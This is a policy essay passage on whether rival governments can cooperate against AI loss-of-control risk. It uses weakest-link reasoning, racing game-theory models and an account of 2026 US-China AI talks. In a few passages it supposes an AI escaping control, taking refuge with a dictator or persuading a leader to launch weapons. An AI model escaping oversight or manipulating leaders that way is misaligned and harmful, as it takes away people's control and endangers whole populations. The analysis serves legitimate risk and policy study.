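The economist Jack Hirshleifer described problems of this kind in 1983, using the example of a low-lying island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall along their own land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch and floods everyone, so an owner who builds higher than the neighbours gains nothing. He contrasted this with cases where only the best contribution counts. When several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, for example, a hit by any of them protects everyone.

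Under Hinton's plan for sharing safety research, one institute could discover how to make an AI benevolent, and every country could benefit. But every laboratory able to build a superintelligence would then have to apply the technique properly, and the least careful one might not.

In *Nexus*, Harari calls dictators probably the weakest point in humanity's defence against AI, because an AI would have fewer people to win over in a dictatorship. He gives the example of a paranoid dictator who lets an AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. If the AI made a mistake or pursued an unexpected goal, people in democracies would die too.

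To see how much the weakest contributor can matter, suppose that four projects are trying to build a superintelligence. Three have a 2% chance each of losing control of it, the fourth has a 20% chance, and a failure anywhere is a disaster everywhere. If the projects fail independently, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.98³ × 0.80 ≈ 25%

Making the first three projects perfectly safe would lower the world's risk only to 20%. Halving the fourth project's risk would lower the world's risk to about 15%, and making the fourth as safe as the others would lower it to about 8%. The careful countries would therefore gain more by helping the careless one reduce its risk than by perfecting their own projects, even if the careless one were a rival.

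These numbers are invented, and the careless project does not have to belong to an autocracy. A democracy with ten companies, each with a 2% chance of failure, would have an 18% chance of at least one failure, which is almost as high as the single careless project's chance.

The calculation also assumes that no other country can contain an AI once it has escaped. That may be true of a superintelligence, but an AI of moderate ability might fail to establish itself in a country with alert engineers and well-defended networks. If other countries could contain half of all escapes, the world's risk in the example would fall from 25% to about 13%. Good institutions at home therefore offer some protection against a failure abroad, as long as the AI can be contained.

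An AI could also escape in a democracy and find refuge in a dictatorship. A ruler it had won over could give it data centres, bank accounts and legal grounds for turning foreign inspectors away. Other governments would then have to choose between tolerating the AI and attacking a sovereign state. The ruler's usefulness to the AI would depend on what the ruler controlled. A poor dictatorship with few advanced chips could offer little computing power, whereas Russia or North Korea could offer nuclear weapons.

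Other countries may also mistake a failure for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in the Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how the American or Chinese government would assure the other that it had not attacked deliberately if its AI agents broke into the other's sensitive infrastructure. An AI far too weak to take over a country might then start a war between two. A secretive government might find it harder to convince a rival that the intrusion was an accident, because journalists and courts could not confirm its account.

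### When shared danger is enough to stop a race

Hinton infers from the shared danger that rival governments will cooperate. Whether they do depends on what each expects to gain by racing ahead. Suppose a country's rival has agreed to hold back. Let *L* be the chance that racing ends in a loss of control, *W* the value of winning, *D* the loss in a disaster and *S* the value of mutual restraint. Racing is then worth, on average,

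(1 − *L*)*W* − *LD*

and holding back is worth *S*. Racing is the worse choice when

*L* > (*W* − *S*) / (*W* + *D*)

If *W* is 10, *S* is 6 and *D* is 100, the threshold is 4/110, or about 3.6%. A government that cared nothing for other countries would therefore still hold back if it put the risk at 5%. This supports Hinton's inference, because it shows that even a small chance of disaster can outweigh a valuable prize.

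But a government acts on the risk it believes in. If the true risk is 10% and a president thinks it is 1%, racing seems worth 8.9, which is better than 6. Christiano estimates that a takeover is about as likely as not if companies go as fast as they can, which is far above the threshold. A leader who calls such warnings a conspiracy, as Trump did in September, may well put the risk below it.

Fear of a rival can restart the race even if both governments recognise the danger. Suppose that *L* is 10% when one country races alone and 15% when both race, because each cuts corners to stay ahead. Suppose also that each has an even chance of winning when both race, and that a country loses 10 if its rival wins. The table shows the average result for one country under each combination of choices.

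| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 6 | −19 |
| Country races | −1 | −15 |

Each country prefers mutual restraint most. But a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too, since −15 is less bad than −19. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does.

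*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, so governments can avoid it if they have enough evidence that their rivals are holding back. It assigns each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. These payoffs assume that racing alone is far worse for a state than mutual restraint, which a government sceptical of the danger would dispute. In the table above, lowering *L* to 1% turns the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

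Katzke and Futerman also argue that inspections need not be perfect, because a state gains so much from mutual restraint that it should accept some risk of being cheated. With the numbers in the table, a country should hold back if it is at least 36% confident that its rival will. But if both governments put *L* at 5% for a lone racer and 7.5% for a two-sided race, the required confidence rises to 82%, and it approaches 100% as *L* falls towards 3.6%. Imperfect inspections are therefore enough only for governments that already take the danger seriously. Scientific evidence that persuaded both governments of a higher *L* could help a treaty as much as better satellite monitoring would.

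Another of Katzke and Futerman's examples shows how a government could knowingly risk human extinction. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either a loss of control or Chinese military dominance. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. A government that thought extinction much worse than foreign domination might stop.

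A ruler's personal stake can also affect the threshold. A dictator who hoped an obedient superintelligence would keep him in power for life might value winning at 50 instead of 10. This would raise the threshold from 3.6% to about 29%, so he would race at risks that would deter most of his subjects. Another dictator might fear a disaster more than an elected leader does, since losing power could mean death. If *D* were 200 for him, the threshold would be only about 2%. An elected leader who expected to leave office before anything went wrong might count only half the loss, and would race at any risk below about 7%.

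Hinton's remark that the Chinese Communist Party does not want to lose power to an AI is about *D*. It leaves out *W*, the power that the party, or its leader, might gain from a superintelligence that obeyed. The head of an American company or an American president could be tempted by the same power. Regime type probably affects *W* and *D*, but it could make a government either more or less likely to race.

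### Whether a democracy should try to win

The example of the four projects can also be used to argue for racing. If one of the careful projects finished first and forced the rest to stop, the risk to the world would be 2% instead of 25%. A democracy that believed it was much more careful than its rivals could therefore claim to be racing for everyone's safety.

People who want democracies to lead in AI usually stress what a dictatorship might do with superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", which holds that the first to build advanced enough AI could overpower everyone else. On this view, once AI can do most AI research, a small lead would grow until nobody could catch up, and the leader could use new weapons to disable its opponents easily. The paper quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former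 OpenAI researcher who thinks a lead of mere months could be decisive, and Amodei, who hoped in a 2024 essay that democracies could turn superior AI into a lasting advantage.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States offer China a deal once it is clear that the Americans will win the AI race. China would accept limits on its AI in return for a share of the benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs. But nobody could enforce that promise against a country with a decisive military advantage, so China might prefer to sabotage the American project while it still could, one of the outcomes Aschenbrenner hopes the deal would prevent.

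Amadori and colleagues point out that the dominance doctrine relies on the winner being able to control its superintelligence. People who expect humanity to lose control agree with much of the doctrine, including its forecast of rapid progress, but not with this assumption. If they are right, the race determines only which country loses control first.

Katzke and Futerman wrote *The Manhattan Trap* partly in response to growing American interest in such a race. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, but argue that, if so, the race is more dangerous in three ways.

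If China believed that an American superintelligence could disable its nuclear weapons, it would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project succeeded. The United States could try to prevent this by hiding its progress, but that would be difficult for such a large effort. If China could steal the research, it might feel less need to attack, but then the United States would lose its lead. An extremely close race might also deter an attack, because China would still hope to win, but neither side would then have time to spare for safety.

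A decisive advantage would also probably require AI to improve very quickly, since rivals could keep up with slow progress or intervene against it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a sudden jump would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and existing methods might not work on a system so much more capable. *L* is therefore likely to be high in the same scenario where winning is most valuable. If *W* and *L* rise together, the case for racing could be no stronger than before.

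Katzke and Futerman agree that a world led by a democratic United States would be better than one led by China or Russia, but they doubt that the United States would remain democratic once a few people controlled a superintelligence.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States and China should agree not to build superintelligence, and they think each could check that the other was complying. Arms control is easiest when a weapon is easy to tell apart from civilian technology and few other activities depend on it, because inspectors can then look for the weapon without learning much else. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet these conditions because it would need enormous new data centres that satellites could see. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread training across many sites or make it much more efficient.

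This part of the argument is weaker than the part about the dangers. OpenAI sells AI to the public, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has described superintelligence as the company's aim. A satellite photograph of a large data centre can't show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a system that both governments have promised not to build. Inspectors might have to examine the software, including the commercial and military secrets that make governments reluctant to let inspectors in.

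Regime type could make compliance with a treaty easier to check in some countries than in others. Katzke and Futerman suggest whistleblowers as one source of evidence, alongside outside auditors and controls built into chips. An American engineer who wanted to expose a secret project could go to a journalist or a member of Congress. A Chinese engineer would have fewer people to tell and would face greater risks. China might therefore learn about American cheating more easily than the United States would learn about Chinese cheating. A treaty could compensate by requiring more inspections in the more secretive country, but that country's government would probably object.

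The dispute over who should lead often combines two questions: whether an American AGI would be easier to control than a Chinese one, and whether Americans would use it better. Someone could reasonably prefer American dominance to Chinese dominance without thinking that American engineers were better at controlling AI. Yudkowsky and Soares expect laboratories in both countries to lose control because they use the same methods, and Hinton thinks Chinese leaders understand the danger better than American ones.

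Engineers and journalists can expose unsafe work more freely in a democracy, but nobody has shown that this makes an American laboratory ten times less likely than a rival to lose control of an AI, with a 2% chance instead of 20%. If the chances were 8% for the American laboratory and 10% for the rival, an American victory that stopped all other projects would still reduce the world's risk, but rushing to win could easily cancel the difference. The case for a democratic lead is stronger when the leader uses the extra time to test its systems, which is the reason Amodei now gives for wanting one.

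### What rival governments have agreed

The best evidence that very different regimes can cooperate against a shared danger comes from the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. The agreement committed them to keeping the line open but did not limit their weapons. In 1971 they went further and promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war.

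The Americans also shared some safety ideas without a treaty. In 1962 a senior Pentagon official gave a public speech about electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would install them too. Hinton's proposal for sharing safety research is similar, although it may be harder to separate a method of control from an AI model than a lock from a bomb.

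Whether the United States and the Soviet Union kept their promises to give up weapons depended heavily on inspection. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles allowed each side to inspect the other's sites, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built up a huge germ warfare programme after joining. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian president acknowledged the military's responsibility only in 1992.

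The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak is a worrying precedent for AI. The Soviet government had good reason to fear an epidemic, but it kept the leak secret from other countries and even from its own doctors. An autocracy may share the world's interest in preventing a disaster and still hide the first sign of one. Other countries escaped the consequences because the anthrax did not spread from person to person, but they might not escape the consequences of an AI that could copy itself.

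The United States and China have so far agreed on much less. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a political statement without inspections or penalties, and TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* notes that little further cooperation followed until 2026. Both governments gave up little by agreeing, since neither had announced a wish to let a computer launch its missiles. The agreement also wouldn't be broken if an AI persuaded a president to fire, because a human would still have made the decision.

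Scientists have asked for more than governments have promised. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, Hinton and other researchers, including the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a statement on keeping advanced AI under human control. They called on developers to show that their systems are safe before releasing them, and on governments to agree on limits that others could verify. Participants at a 2024 meeting in the same series, held in Beijing, had proposed specific limits, including one on AI that would substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction. Experts from both countries can agree on the danger, but their statements did not bind any government or company.

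Official contacts resumed in May 2026, when Trump and Xi met in Beijing and agreed to start a dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said its main aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, according to TAG24. Rival governments can agree on this without limiting themselves. By September, Bessent had also mentioned AI agents that nobody could control as a possible topic, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

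Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session in September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. During Xi's visit to Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and to hold another session by November. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) quotes the White House describing the dialogue as a place to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) describes it in almost the same words. The governments had therefore committed to talks, but neither had promised to delay or limit any AI system. Trump and Xi both resisted calls from parts of the technology industry to slow down, according to ABP Live's *Trump Hails ‘Very Productive’ Talks With Xi Jinping, Says ‘Tremendous Things’ Ahead*.

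They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This covers far more than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but the public evidence for it comes from the American side. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention any limit on military AI.

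TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check the military commitment. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. An officer who approved a thousand strikes by pressing one button might satisfy the agreement. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to tell whether that officer had thought about the decision.

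Trump's statements that week were mixed. On the day of the meeting he rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them. At the same press conference he said, "Whoever wins SI wins", using his preferred abbreviation for "super intelligence", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026).

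These statements are compatible if Trump thinks the United States can reduce a few shared risks and still win. Kyle Chan, a Brookings Institution fellow quoted by the Straits Times, suggests that Trump's confidence in an American lead makes him more willing to talk. It also makes him less willing to stop, because a leader who expects to win gives up more by holding back. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

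The 2026 contacts support Hinton's claim that both governments see some shared danger, but they do not show that either will give up an advantage to reduce it. They do suggest that the difference between the two regimes is not the obstacle to a stronger agreement. The Soviet Union was also a one-party state, and it eventually accepted American inspectors at its missile bases. An agreement on AI would also need officials who can carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and define thresholds, the leaders' endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process".

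The incident channel could still help if an AI from one country attacked the other's power grid, since a quick explanation might prevent retaliation. Its usefulness depends on details neither government has published. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by the Straits Times, asks who will sit at each end and whether an "incident" includes a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash. Even a well-staffed channel would give no warning if the country where the AI escaped chose not to use it. The 1971 nuclear agreement required each side to report its own accidents, but the published terms of the AI channel don't.
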